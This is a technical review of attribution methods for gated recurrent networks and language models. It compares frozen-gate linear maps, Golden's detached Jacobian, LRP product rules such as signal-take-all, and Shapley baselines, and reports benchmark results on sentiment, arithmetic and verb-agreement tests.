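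| a | True output | Tangent map | Frozen-gate map |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.04 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Near a = 0 the tangent map is far more accurate. At a = 0.1 its error is about 0.00004, compared with 0.05 for the frozen-gate map. At a = 4 both are wrong by about 1, because the gate has nearly reached its maximum while the tangent keeps rising. At a = −4 the tangent map gives −1, although the true output always lies between 0 and 2 when b = 2.

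The frozen-gate map gives 1 in every row because its coefficient for a is zero, although a alone can move the output almost anywhere between 0 and 2. The map is exact when only b changes. For example, it correctly gives 5 when a = 0 and b = 10. But in a real network, the gate and the signal usually depend on the same input, so changing the input changes both.

One advantage of the frozen-gate map is that it needs no constant term. At a = 1 and b = 2, the Jacobian's entries are 0.393 and 0.731. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.393 + 1.462 = 1.855, but the output is 1.462, so the tangent map needs a constant of −0.393. The frozen-gate map gives 0.731 · 2 = 1.462 exactly. It therefore divides the whole output among the inputs, as many attribution methods are designed to do, but it attributes all of the output to the signal and none to the gate.

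### Unrolling an LSTM's memory

Frozen gates have a long history in the study of LSTMs. The cell's update is c(t) = i(t) ⊙ z(t) + f(t) ⊙ c(t−1), where z(t) is the candidate for storage. Substituting the same formula for c(t−1), then for c(t−2), and so on back to an empty memory gives the final memory as a sum over all steps:

c(T) = Σₜ f(T) ⊙ … ⊙ f(t+1) ⊙ i(t) ⊙ z(t).

Each candidate's contribution to the memory is exactly the candidate multiplied by its own input gate and by every later forget gate. If we treat the gates as constants, the memory is linear in the candidates.

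Suppose a memory with one unit processes three words. The words add 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 to it (the input gate times the candidate), and the forget gate is 0.5 at the second and third steps. The memory is then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.45 after the three words, respectively.

| Word | Amount written | Share kept to the end | Term in the sum | Change in memory at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
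| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The last two columns have the same total but divide it very differently among the words. The third word added a positive amount to the memory, but the memory still fell at that step because the forget gate removed more. The sum assigns this loss to the earlier words whose contributions the gate reduced, while the step-by-step changes assign it to the third word.

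In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) turned both columns into word scores. An LSTM classifier computes a class score by multiplying a row of weights by the final output, o(T) ⊙ tanh(c(T)). Their simpler method, cell difference, multiplies the change in tanh(c) at each word by the final output gate and the class weights. Their main method, cell decomposition, first multiplies each earlier memory by all the forget gates that follow it, so it measures changes in the running total of the terms in the sum. Both methods then exponentiate the results, because softmax exponentiates the class scores. The product of the word scores is therefore the exponential of the class score.

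The tanh function makes the scores depend on word order. In the example, the running totals are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45, and their tanh values are about 0.197, 0.245 and 0.422. The first and third words each contribute 0.20 to the memory, but their scores are 0.197 and 0.177, because tanh has begun to flatten by the third word.

To test these scores, Murdoch and Szlam used them to find phrases of one to five words that consistently favoured one class, then built a classifier that finds the highest-ranked phrase in a text and returns its class. On WikiMovies, a set of questions about films with answers in Wikipedia articles, the LSTM answered 80.1% of the questions correctly. The phrase classifier reached 74.3% with cell decomposition, 69.4% with cell difference and 57.4% with gradients. So the scores contain information about what the LSTM uses. However, the phrase ranking averages scores over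 many texts, so it could work well even if the scores for individual predictions were often wrong.

A later comparison suggests that they often were. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, compared LSTM word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same movie reviews. They assumed that these coefficients are a reasonable guide to each word's sentiment. Cell decomposition was among the methods with correlations of 0.51 or less, while the best two reached 0.76 and 0.72. Cell decomposition also failed to mark "favorite" as positive in the phrase "used to be my favorite".

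The unrolled sum helps explain this failure. The candidate at "favorite" is tanh(Wz x(t) + Uz y(t−1) + bz), which depends on the previous output, y(t−1), and therefore on "used to be my". The term labelled "favorite" is the contribution of everything the network added to its memory at that word, including the effect of the earlier words. Because the candidates are nonlinear in the words, freezing the gates makes the memory linear in the candidates but not in the words.

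### Additive decomposition for GRUs and LSTMs

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, applied the same idea to the network's state instead of its memory cell. Their method, REAT, assumes that the state follows the rule

h(t) = α(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + new evidence,

where α(t) is the share of the old state that the network keeps. A word's score is its new evidence, h(t) − α(t) ⊙ h(t−1), multiplied by all later values of α and then by the class weights.

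A GRU follows this rule exactly, with α(t) = 1 − u(t) in the notation used above. An LSTM does not, because its output passes through tanh and the output gate. Du and colleagues treat tanh as if it left the memory unchanged, which gives α(t) = f(t) ⊙ o(t)/o(t−1). This approximation is reasonable for small memories (tanh(0.2) is 0.197) but poor for large ones (tanh(2) is 0.964). It also allows α to exceed 1, even though they define it as a share. For example, if the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8, α is 3.6.

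Even so, the LSTM's word scores always add up to the class score. Whatever the values of α, each word's h(t) cancels in the full sum against the amount subtracted in the next word's score, leaving only the final state. Setting every α to 1 makes each word's score depend on the plain change in state at that word, and the scores still add up correctly. The fact that a method's scores add up to the output is therefore not evidence that it has divided the output properly.

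The same cancellation applies to phrases. REAT has a separate formula for a phrase's score, but the result equals the sum of the scores of its words. A phrase such as "not good" therefore gets no extra term for the combination. Any effect of "not" on "good" is already included in the score for "good", through the state that the network carried into that step.

Du and colleagues tested REAT on a GRU, an LSTM and a bidirectional GRU, which reads the text in both directions. In 142 movie reviews with two parts joined by "but", they deleted the part with the higher score and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means the method identified a part the network relied on.

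| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Change in state (every α = 1) | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

REAT did best on all three networks, although its lead over the gradient times the input was small for the GRU. The first two rows give the most informative comparison, because those methods differ only in whether they account for forgetting. The authors attribute the other methods' weaker results partly to having to add up word scores to score each part of a review. But REAT's scores for longer passages are also sums of word scores, so that can't be the reason. In reviews of this form, the part after "but" often contains the verdict, so always deleting that part would have been a useful baseline.

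The second test used 78 movie reviews and 99 Yelp reviews, each containing both a clearly positive and a clearly negative word. A method passed on a review if it gave the positive word the higher score for positive sentiment. REAT ranked the words correctly in 84% to 93% of cases. It came first in four of the six combinations of network and dataset, tied with the plain change in state in one, and lost to it in the other. Some of these margins are tiny. REAT's lead for the GRU on the movie reviews, 85.9% against 84.6%, is a single review. The test also assumes that the words affect the network's prediction as a person would expect, so a faithful explanation of a mistaken network would fail.

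REAT can help find such mistakes. The LSTM classified a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT attributed the largest contribution to "terribly". Du and colleagues then found that both "terrible" and "terribly" had consistently negative scores across the data, which suggests that the network had not learned that "terribly" can mean "extremely".

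### How much of the context is in the gates

Treating gates as constants matters most if the network relies heavily on them. Levy, Lee and colleagues measured this reliance in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) by removing parts of LSTMs and retraining them. One variant replaces the candidate's tanh layer with a linear function of the current word alone. Another also computes the gates from the current word alone. A third removes the gates, leaving a plain recurrent network.

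| Network | Language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) | Translation, BLEU score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 38.2 |
| Candidate from current word only | 80.5 | 37.8 |
| Candidate and gates from current word only | 83.3 | 37.0 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 26.5 |

Removing the context from the candidate did little harm and even helped in language modelling, while removing the gates did a great deal of harm. Levy and colleagues conclude that the gates are mainly responsible for modelling context. They kept settings that other researchers had tuned for full LSTMs, which makes the simplified networks' good results more convincing.

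In the variant whose candidate depends only on the current word, each term in the unrolled sum is a set of weights multiplied by a linear function of one word. Freezing the gates therefore makes the memory exactly linear in the word vectors, so the earlier objection about "favorite" no longer applies. But context now acts only through the weights, which the frozen-gate map holds fixed. The map shows how much of each word survived to the end, but not which words caused others to be discarded. If a word such as "but" makes the network discard what came before, it does so through the forget gate, and the map leaves out that effect.

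### Golden's detached Jacobian

Levy and colleagues call the unrolled memory a "cousin" of self-attention, because both compute weighted sums over a text with weights that depend on the text. Freezing these weights makes attention layers linear too. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Nelson Elhage and colleagues analysed attention-only transformers as linear circuits. If the attention weights are fixed at their values on one text, each layer outputs fixed weighted averages of linear functions of its input, so a stack of these layers is also linear.

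Elhage and colleagues' approach covered small models without feed-forward or normalisation layers. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extended it to complete language models by freezing one factor in every product.

| Component | Frozen | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Swish(Wx) | Zx |
| Swish or GELU without a second signal | the factor that multiplies x | x |
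| RMSNorm | the size by which it divides | the vector it divides |
| Attention | the softmax weights | the values |

RMSNorm is the form of normalisation in many current models. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries.

Freezing the factors requires only a small change to the software. Programs that compute derivatives automatically have a "detach" command, which makes them treat a number as a constant when they differentiate. The command does not alter the number itself, so the model's output stays the same. Golden detaches the frozen factors and computes the Jacobian, which he calls the detached Jacobian. It contains one matrix for each token (a word or part of a word) in the input. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input vector and adding the results gives the model's output vector, from which the model predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, whose vectors have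 3,072 entries, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. The method requires linear layers without biases, which many openly available models have. Computing the detached Jacobian for a text of eight tokens takes about ten seconds on one graphics processor.

Golden tested it on the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and on several other models. With 64-bit numbers, the reconstructed output differed from the real one by less than one part in 10^13. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), included a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model and reported relative errors of about 10^−6 with 32-bit numbers and 10^−3 with 16-bit numbers. The errors shrink along with rounding errors, as expected if the reconstruction is an algebraic identity.

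The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the input in the same way, gave a result far from the output. Normalisation is a simple example of why this happens. Dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and lengthening the vector doesn't change that result, so the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by (3, 4) is (0, 0). With the length frozen at 5, the matrix divides each entry by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). But the tangent map also includes the constant f(x₀) − J(x₀)x₀, which makes it match both the output and the slopes at x₀, so this comparison does not show that the tangent map is worse.

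Golden examined each token's matrix with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix links the two directions. He summarised the spread of these values as the stable rank, the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. The stable rank is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero. Singular values of 10 and 1 give a stable rank of 101/100 = 1.01.

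Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The directions also corresponded to recognisable words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its strongest output directions matched possible next words such as "most" and "first", and its input directions matched words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin". In Qwen 3 14B, recognisable words appeared from about layer 25, including related words that are not in the prompt, such as "highway" and "exit".

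Golden concludes that a few pairs of directions are enough to approximate the whole computation. A low stable rank does not guarantee this, because the size of each pair's contribution is its singular value multiplied by how far the input vector extends along the pair's input direction. If the singular values are 10 and 1 but the input vector is perpendicular to the first input direction, the first pair contributes nothing and the second produces the entire output.

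He also used the matrices to change what models write. He computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the input vectors of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations at that layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge in sentences about Arizona and New York.

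Golden takes these pilot results as a sign that the matrices capture real semantic content. The results are better evidence for the output directions than for the rest of the matrix. A matrix dominated by one pair of directions turns nearly every input into a multiple of the same output vector. If the steering matrices have that form, the experiment resembles the established method of adding a fixed vector to the activations. Adding the strongest output direction alone, at a matching size, would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

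### Whether language models are locally linear

Golden called language models locally linear in the title of his earlier version, but in the later text he calls them "pointwise" linear and states that they are not piecewise linear. The matrix reproduces the output only at the exact input where he computed it, and he notes that it would be extremely different even a short distance away.

He adds that this may matter less for language models, because their inputs are always vectors for actual tokens, never points in between. That is a good reason to ignore tiny changes to the input. But explaining a prediction often involves asking what would happen if one word were different, and replacing a word moves the input much further. There is no reason to expect a model that fails at short distances to work at longer ones.

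Strong curvature, to which Golden attributes the failure, is only part of the cause. The tangent map is also inexact when the function is curved, but it has the right slopes at the input. The frozen-gate map usually has the wrong slopes even there, as its coefficient of zero for a in the sigmoid example shows.

The exact reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a network has the form A(x)x, computing A at an input and multiplying it by that input must return the output. The numerical test is a useful check that the software froze every necessary term and that no biases remain, but it would succeed equally well for a randomly initialised model with the same architecture.

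A linear map can exactly reproduce any function's output at any single nonzero input. If the input vector is x₀ and the output vector is y₀, the matrix y₀x₀′/(x₀′x₀) turns x₀ into y₀. Building this matrix requires no knowledge of how the function works, and its stable rank is 1. Its only output direction is the output, which would decode to the model's likely next words, and its only input direction is the input, which would decode to the prompt. With several tokens, one can build such a matrix for each token, each producing an equal share of the output. A low stable rank and recognisable words are therefore partly to be expected from any matrix that reproduces the output, and these matrices would make a good baseline for Golden's.

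The deeper difficulty is that the frozen-gate map is not unique. Each row of a 3,072-column matrix has 3,072 coefficients, but matching one output entry at one input gives only one equation for them. Different choices about what to freeze give different solutions. For example, a single SwiGLU unit with gate Swish(x₁) and signal x₂ outputs 3.93 · 3 = 11.78 at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. Because Swish(x₁) is x₁ · sigm(x₁), one can freeze the gate and let x₂ vary, or freeze the signal and the sigmoid and let x₁ vary.

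| Frozen | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Reconstructed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, Swish(x₁) | 0 | 3.93 | 11.78 |
| Signal and sigmoid, x₂ and sigm(x₁) | 2.95 | 0 | 11.78 |
| Average of the two maps | 1.47 | 1.96 | 11.78 |

All three maps are exact at this input, but one attributes the output to x₂, one to x₁, and one to both equally. Their reconstruction error is the same, so choosing between them requires an argument about the roles of the two factors.

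Whether the gate or the signal carries the content depends on the trained network, not just the architecture. In particular cases, some evidence supports the usual argument that the gate controls the flow of information while the signal carries the content. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied a direction in small language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones. He reports that just after the layers where this separation is clearest, the feed-forward layers work against it through the signal and not the gate. Levy and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite for LSTMs, where the gates do most of the combining of words. The distinction between gate and signal is weaker in SwiGLU than in an LSTM, because SwiGLU's gate can also amplify or reverse the signal.

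### Uses of the frozen-gate map

The frozen-gate map gives the exact output the network would produce if its input vectors changed, by any amount, while every gate, attention weight and normalising factor kept its recorded value. Researchers can carry out this intervention on a real model by storing those values from one run and inserting them into another. Comparing the result with an ordinary run on the new input shows how much the changes in the gates matter.

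The slopes of the two maps can be compared in the same way. Subtracting the frozen-gate map's coefficients from the Jacobian leaves the part of each slope that acts through the gates. In the sigmoid example, the Jacobian's entries for a and b are 0.5 and 0.5, and the frozen-gate map's are 0 and 0.5. The difference is 0.5 for a and 0 for b, which is correct because only a acts through the gate. Where the difference is small, the choice between the two maps matters little for small changes in the input.

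For larger changes, such as replacing a word, one can split the change in output exactly:

f(x) − f(x₀) = A(x₀)(x − x₀) + (A(x) − A(x₀))x.

The first term is the effect of the change in input with the gates held at their old values, and the second is the effect of the change in the gates. If a rises from 0 to 4 and b from 2 to 3, the output of sigm(a)·b rises from 1 to 2.95. The first term accounts for 0.50 of the rise and the second for 1.45. It is equally valid to hold the gates at their new values when measuring the input's effect, which gives 0.98 for the signal and 0.96 for the gate. The two splits differ by 0.48, the part of the rise that occurs only because both factors changed.

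## Dividing a product's credit between gate and signal

If a gated unit outputs 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, setting either factor to zero would remove the whole output, so arithmetic alone does not determine how to divide the 0.4 between the gate and the signal. Attribution methods that work backwards through a network need a rule for dividing it. Much of the research on such rules concerns layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

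### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. It treats the output to be explained, such as the score for one class, as relevance and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a share. The shares that a unit passes back must add up to the relevance it received. Arras and colleagues compare this conservation requirement to Kirchhoff's law for electric current. The inputs' shares therefore add up to the output, apart from whatever the biases absorb.

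In a linear layer, each unit's total is a sum of terms, and LRP gives each input relevance in proportion to its term. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, illustrates this with a person who pays tax on the combined income from two jobs. If the jobs pay 300 and 100 and the person keeps 320 after tax, LRP attributes 240 of the 320 to the first job and 80 to the second. The tax can be any function of the combined income, just as the activation can be any function of a unit's total.

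In symbols, the linear rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢ is an input to the layer, wᵢⱼ its weight in unit j, zⱼ that unit's total and Rⱼ that unit's relevance. Software usually adds a small stabiliser, ε, to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. A bias is one more term in the total, and the relevance it receives stops there.

In a ReLU network with ε = 0, LRP with this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that the two methods differ once a network contains products or other activation functions, as an LSTM does.

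Conservation remains a common requirement. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies LRP to networks that store each node's history in a memory, typically updated by an LSTM or GRU. It traces predictions back to past events, with scores that add up to the network's output. However, as the REAT example showed, conservation determines the sum of the scores but leaves open how credit is divided.

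### Why the gradient counts a product twice

Suppose the gate and the signal are both linear functions of the input without constants, so that p = (a·x)(b·x). The slope in xᵢ is aᵢ(b·x) + bᵢ(a·x). Multiplying each slope by its input and adding the results gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · (slope in xᵢ) = (a·x)(b·x) + (b·x)(a·x) = 2p.

For p = x₁x₂ at the input (4, 3), the output is 12 and the slopes are 3 and 4. Multiplying each slope by its input gives a score of 12, so each factor gets credit for the entire product and the scores add up to 24. In a stack of N such layers, with no biases or connections that bypass them, the scores add up to 2^N times the output, or 1,024 times for ten layers.

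Halving the scores would correct a single product of linear factors, but not a sigmoid gate. For sigm(a)·b, the gradient-times-input scores add up to sigm(a)·b + sigm′(a)·ab, and the second term can have either sign. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 2, the scores added up to more than the output. With a = −1 and the same b, the output is 0.54, but the scores add up to 0.14.

This problem affected Marco Ancona and colleagues' early comparison of attribution methods on LSTMs, which used ordinary gradients to pass relevance through products. Arras and colleagues consider the comparison's LRP results inconclusive because this procedure violates conservation.

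### Four product rules

Several rules do conserve relevance. Let g be the gate's value, s the signal's value and R the relevance of their product.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Shares for g = 0.8, s = −0.5, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | gR/(g + s) | sR/(g + s) | 2.67 and −1.67 |
| Absolute | abs(g)·R/(abs(g) + abs(s)) | abs(s)·R/(abs(g) + abs(s)) | 0.62 and 0.38 |
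| Half | R/2 | R/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Leila Arras and colleagues proposed signal-take-all in 2017 for sentiment analysis, and Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues used the proportional rule in the same year for machine translation. The half rule comes from *RUDDER*, a reinforcement learning method by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018).

The proportional rule is unstable when the gate and the signal have opposite signs and similar sizes. If s is −0.79 instead of −0.5 in the example, the gate receives 80 and the signal −79. Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable in their sentiment experiments, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

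The proportional and absolute rules also compare the sizes of two quantities that have no common scale. In a SwiGLU layer, multiplying the signal's weights Z by 10 and dividing the output weights V by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But for a unit with a gate of 0.8 and a signal of 0.5, this change reduces the gate's share under the absolute rule from 62% to 14%. The half rule and signal-take-all do not have this problem.

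### The deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all

Arras and colleagues justify signal-take-all with deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives LRP rules by approximating relevance near a point where it is zero. They model the relevance of an LSTM's gated product as

R(u, v) = c · sigm(u) · tanh(v),

where u is the gate's total, v is the signal's total, and c is a constant chosen to match the relevance at the current input. Expanding this function around a zero point (u₀, v₀) gives one first-order term for each factor:

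- gate: c · sigm′(u₀) · tanh(v₀) · (u − u₀)
- signal: c · sigm(u₀) · tanh′(v₀) · (v − v₀)

A sigmoid is never zero, so the relevance can be zero only where v₀ = 0. The nearest such point to (u, v) is (u, 0), which differs only in the signal. The gate's term is therefore zero, and the signal's term is c · sigm(u) · v.

The signal's term differs from the relevance because it contains v where the model has tanh(v). The difference is about 1% at v = 0.2, but at v = 2 the term is more than twice the relevance. Arras and colleagues note that this mismatch disappears if the signal is linear or uses ReLU.

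A larger limitation is that the argument requires a gate that is never zero. If both factors are linear, as in xy, the product is zero whenever either factor is. The nearest zero point to (4, 3) is (4, 0), so y receives all the relevance, while the nearest to (3, 4) is (0, 4), so x receives it all. The argument therefore assigns all relevance to the smaller factor, regardless of which one is the gate. It also does not establish signal-take-all for SwiGLU, because Swish is zero when its input is zero.

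### The Shapley value and the choice of baseline

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the proceeds of cooperation among participants. Each participant's share is the average of what they add, taken across all the orders in which the participants could join. To apply the Shapley value to a product, we need baseline values g₀ and s₀ to stand for an absent gate and an absent signal.

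There are two possible orders. If the signal joins first, the gate is still at its baseline, and the signal adds g₀(s − s₀). If the signal joins second, it adds g(s − s₀). Averaging these, and doing the same for the gate, gives

φ_s = (s − s₀)(g + g₀)/2 for the signal,

φ_g = (g − g₀)(s + s₀)/2 for the gate.

The two shares add up to gs − g₀s₀, the change from the baseline output. In the earlier example, the output of sigm(a)·b rose by 1.95, from 1 to 2.95. Changing the signal before the gate credits the signal with 0.50 of that rise, and changing it after the gate credits it with 0.98. The signal's Shapley share is the average of these, 0.74, and the gate's share is the remaining 1.21.

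Different baselines produce different rules.

| Gate baseline g₀ | Signal baseline s₀ | Gate's share | Signal's share | Shares for g = 0.9, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | gs/2 | gs/2 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| g | 0 | 0 | gs | 0 and 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | (g − 0.5)s/2 | (g + 0.5)s/2 | 0.20 and 0.70 |

The first row is the half rule, which compares the product with a state in which both factors are absent. The second is signal-take-all, which compares it with a state in which the signal is absent but the gate keeps its value on this input. If the product's relevance is R instead of gs, both shares scale by R/(gs).

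The third row sets the gate's baseline to 0.5, a sigmoid gate's value when its total is zero. A gate below 0.5 then receives a share with the opposite sign to the signal's. With g = 0.1 and s = 1, the shares are −0.2 for the gate and 0.3 for the signal. The gate's share is negative because it lets through less of the signal than it would at 0.5. Neither the half rule nor signal-take-all can produce shares with opposite signs. A gate's average value over a dataset would be another reasonable baseline.

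Shapley shares don't match the proportional or the absolute rule for any pair of fixed baselines, because the shares are polynomials in g and s, while both rules divide by a sum of the factors.

### Signal-take-all as a frozen gate

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that signal-take-all is equivalent to gradient times input with the gate detached, as in Golden's method.

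The proof is short. Let d(z) be the derivative of the output with respect to some internal value z, computed with the gate detached, and define the relevance of z as R(z) = z · d(z). For the product p = g·s:

1. The gate is a constant, so d(g) = 0 and R(g) = 0.
2. The chain rule gives d(s) = g · d(p).
3. Therefore R(s) = s · g · d(p) = p · d(p) = R(p).

The signal receives all the relevance, as the rule requires.

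The equivalence has to hold for the other layers too. In a linear layer, d(zᵢ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ d(zⱼ), and multiplying by zᵢ gives LRP's linear rule with ε = 0. An activation function h needs another modification, so Arras and colleagues write h(z) as z · (h(z)/z) and detach the ratio, which passes the relevance through unchanged. This version of LRP does not divide by small totals in the linear layers, so it needs no stabiliser there.

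They implement the half rule in a similar way, by detaching half of the product:

p = gs/2 + [gs/2, detached].

The value of p is unchanged, but its slopes are half as large, so each factor receives R/2.

Signal-take-all scores are thus the coefficients of a frozen-gate map multiplied by the input. In a SwiGLU layer, the rule freezes the gate Swish(Wx), as Golden did. In an LSTM, LRP also freezes the ratio tanh(z)/z, which makes the frozen map linear in the word vectors, not just in the candidates for storage. The earlier objection to frozen-gate maps therefore applies to these scores too, because freezing other factors would give the same output with different coefficients.

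Rules that send relevance to a sigmoid gate must then divide it among the gate's inputs, and these shares can become very large when the gate's total input z is near zero. The ratio tanh(z)/z stays between 0 and 1, but sigm(z)/z grows without limit in magnitude as z approaches zero, because sigm(0) is 0.5. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and −1.9, so that z = 0.1, and the gate receives a relevance of 1. The linear rule then gives the inputs relevances of 20 and −19. If such a rule performs badly, the cause may be this later step rather than the way it divided the product.

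### Following relevance through an LSTM

Signal-take-all divides the relevance of an LSTM's final memory among the candidates in proportion to their terms in the unrolled sum. In the earlier three-word example, the terms were 0.20, 0.05 and 0.20. If the final memory has a relevance of 0.90, the three candidates receive 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40.

Unlike cell decomposition, LRP then divides each candidate's relevance between the current word and the previous output. If the third candidate's total is 0.4, with 0.3 from the word and 0.1 from the previous output, the word receives 0.30 of the candidate's 0.40 relevance, and the remaining 0.10 goes back to the first two words. Each earlier memory therefore receives relevance through both the next step's forget gate and its own output, as Hao's derivation shows.

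This second route allows LRP to credit a word for changing how the network reads a later word. Arras and colleagues computed signal-take-all scores for 213 two-word phrases such as "not good", all of which the LSTM classified as negative. On average, the negating word scored 2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word scored −1.4. The relevance that "not" receives from the step at "good" comes through the candidate and omits any effect "not" has on the gates at that step.

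### Tests on sentiment and arithmetic

Arras and colleagues compared the four rules on a bidirectional LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They scored the words in 1,849 test sentences, each at least ten words long, and deleted up to five words from each. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the words with the highest relevance for the true class first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance first, which should raise accuracy.

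Arras and colleagues summarise a version of the word-deletion test with up to three deletions on a scale where 0 means no better than deleting words at random and 100 means as good as occlusion. Occlusion replaces each word's vector with zeros and measures the fall in the class's probability.

| Method | Deleting the most relevant words | Deleting the least relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
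| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute | −1 | −1 |
| Half | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an advantage here because it measures nearly the same thing as the test. Signal-take-all came close to occlusion at finding the words that support a class. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, while occlusion runs the network again for every word. The other three rules were of little or no use.

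Real sentences have no known correct scores, so the same researchers also tested the rules on arithmetic. Each input was a sequence of numbers, two of which were marked as relevant by being placed in a separate input channel. The LSTM had to add the two numbers or subtract the second from the first. It had a single memory cell and 17 adjustable parameters, and the team trained 50 such networks for each task. All were accurate on sequences longer than those used in training.

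If a network computes the first number minus the second, the first number's relevance should rise with its value, and the second's should fall as its value rises. The table gives the correlations between each number and its relevance, as percentages averaged over the 50 networks.

| Method | Addition: first, second number | Subtraction: first, second number | Relevance on the two numbers in subtraction |
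|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.995, 99.995 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 99.96, 99.95 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.99, 99.99 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4% |
| Half | 29.0, 51.5 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3% |
| Absolute | 7.0, 12.4 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1% |
| Proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0% |

Only signal-take-all and the gradient times the input passed both tests. Contextual decomposition, another method for LSTMs, passed addition but failed subtraction. Subtraction is harder to explain because the network must keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks were never trained on a sequence with only one relevant number.

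The two successful methods passed for different reasons. A network that accurately adds two numbers over a range of values should have a slope close to 1 for each, whatever happens inside it. Gradient times input gives the right answer because the whole function is nearly linear, even though the method double-counts individual products. Signal-take-all can succeed only if the numbers travel through the signals, so its success is also evidence about how these particular networks work.

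The results for signal-take-all may not be typical. Arras and colleagues report that they get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, and suggest that the gates may then store the numbers' values too. They add that the same can happen when the task is to add numbers that are all positive. A sigmoid gate's value is always positive, which may make positive numbers easier for it to represent. Arras and colleagues describe passing the arithmetic test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

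### Tests on grammatical agreement

Verb agreement provides another approximate way to check explanations. In "the children with the telescope are home", the plural verb agrees with "children", not with the nearer noun "telescope". Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained recurrent networks to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. For correct predictions, they measured how often each explanation method gave its highest score to the verb's subject.

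Two of the networks were quasi-recurrent, meaning they compute gates and candidates from a window of neighbouring words and carry information forward only through a gated sum.

| Method | GRU | Quasi-recurrent GRU | LSTM | Quasi-recurrent LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with signal-take-all | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
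| Always the last word before the verb | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, but Poerner and colleagues did not test any other product rule, so their results support LRP more than they support signal-take-all in particular. Cell decomposition, which also freezes the gates, did equally well on the LSTM. The subject is not always the only valid clue to the verb's number. In "few if any events in history are", "few" also points to a plural verb.

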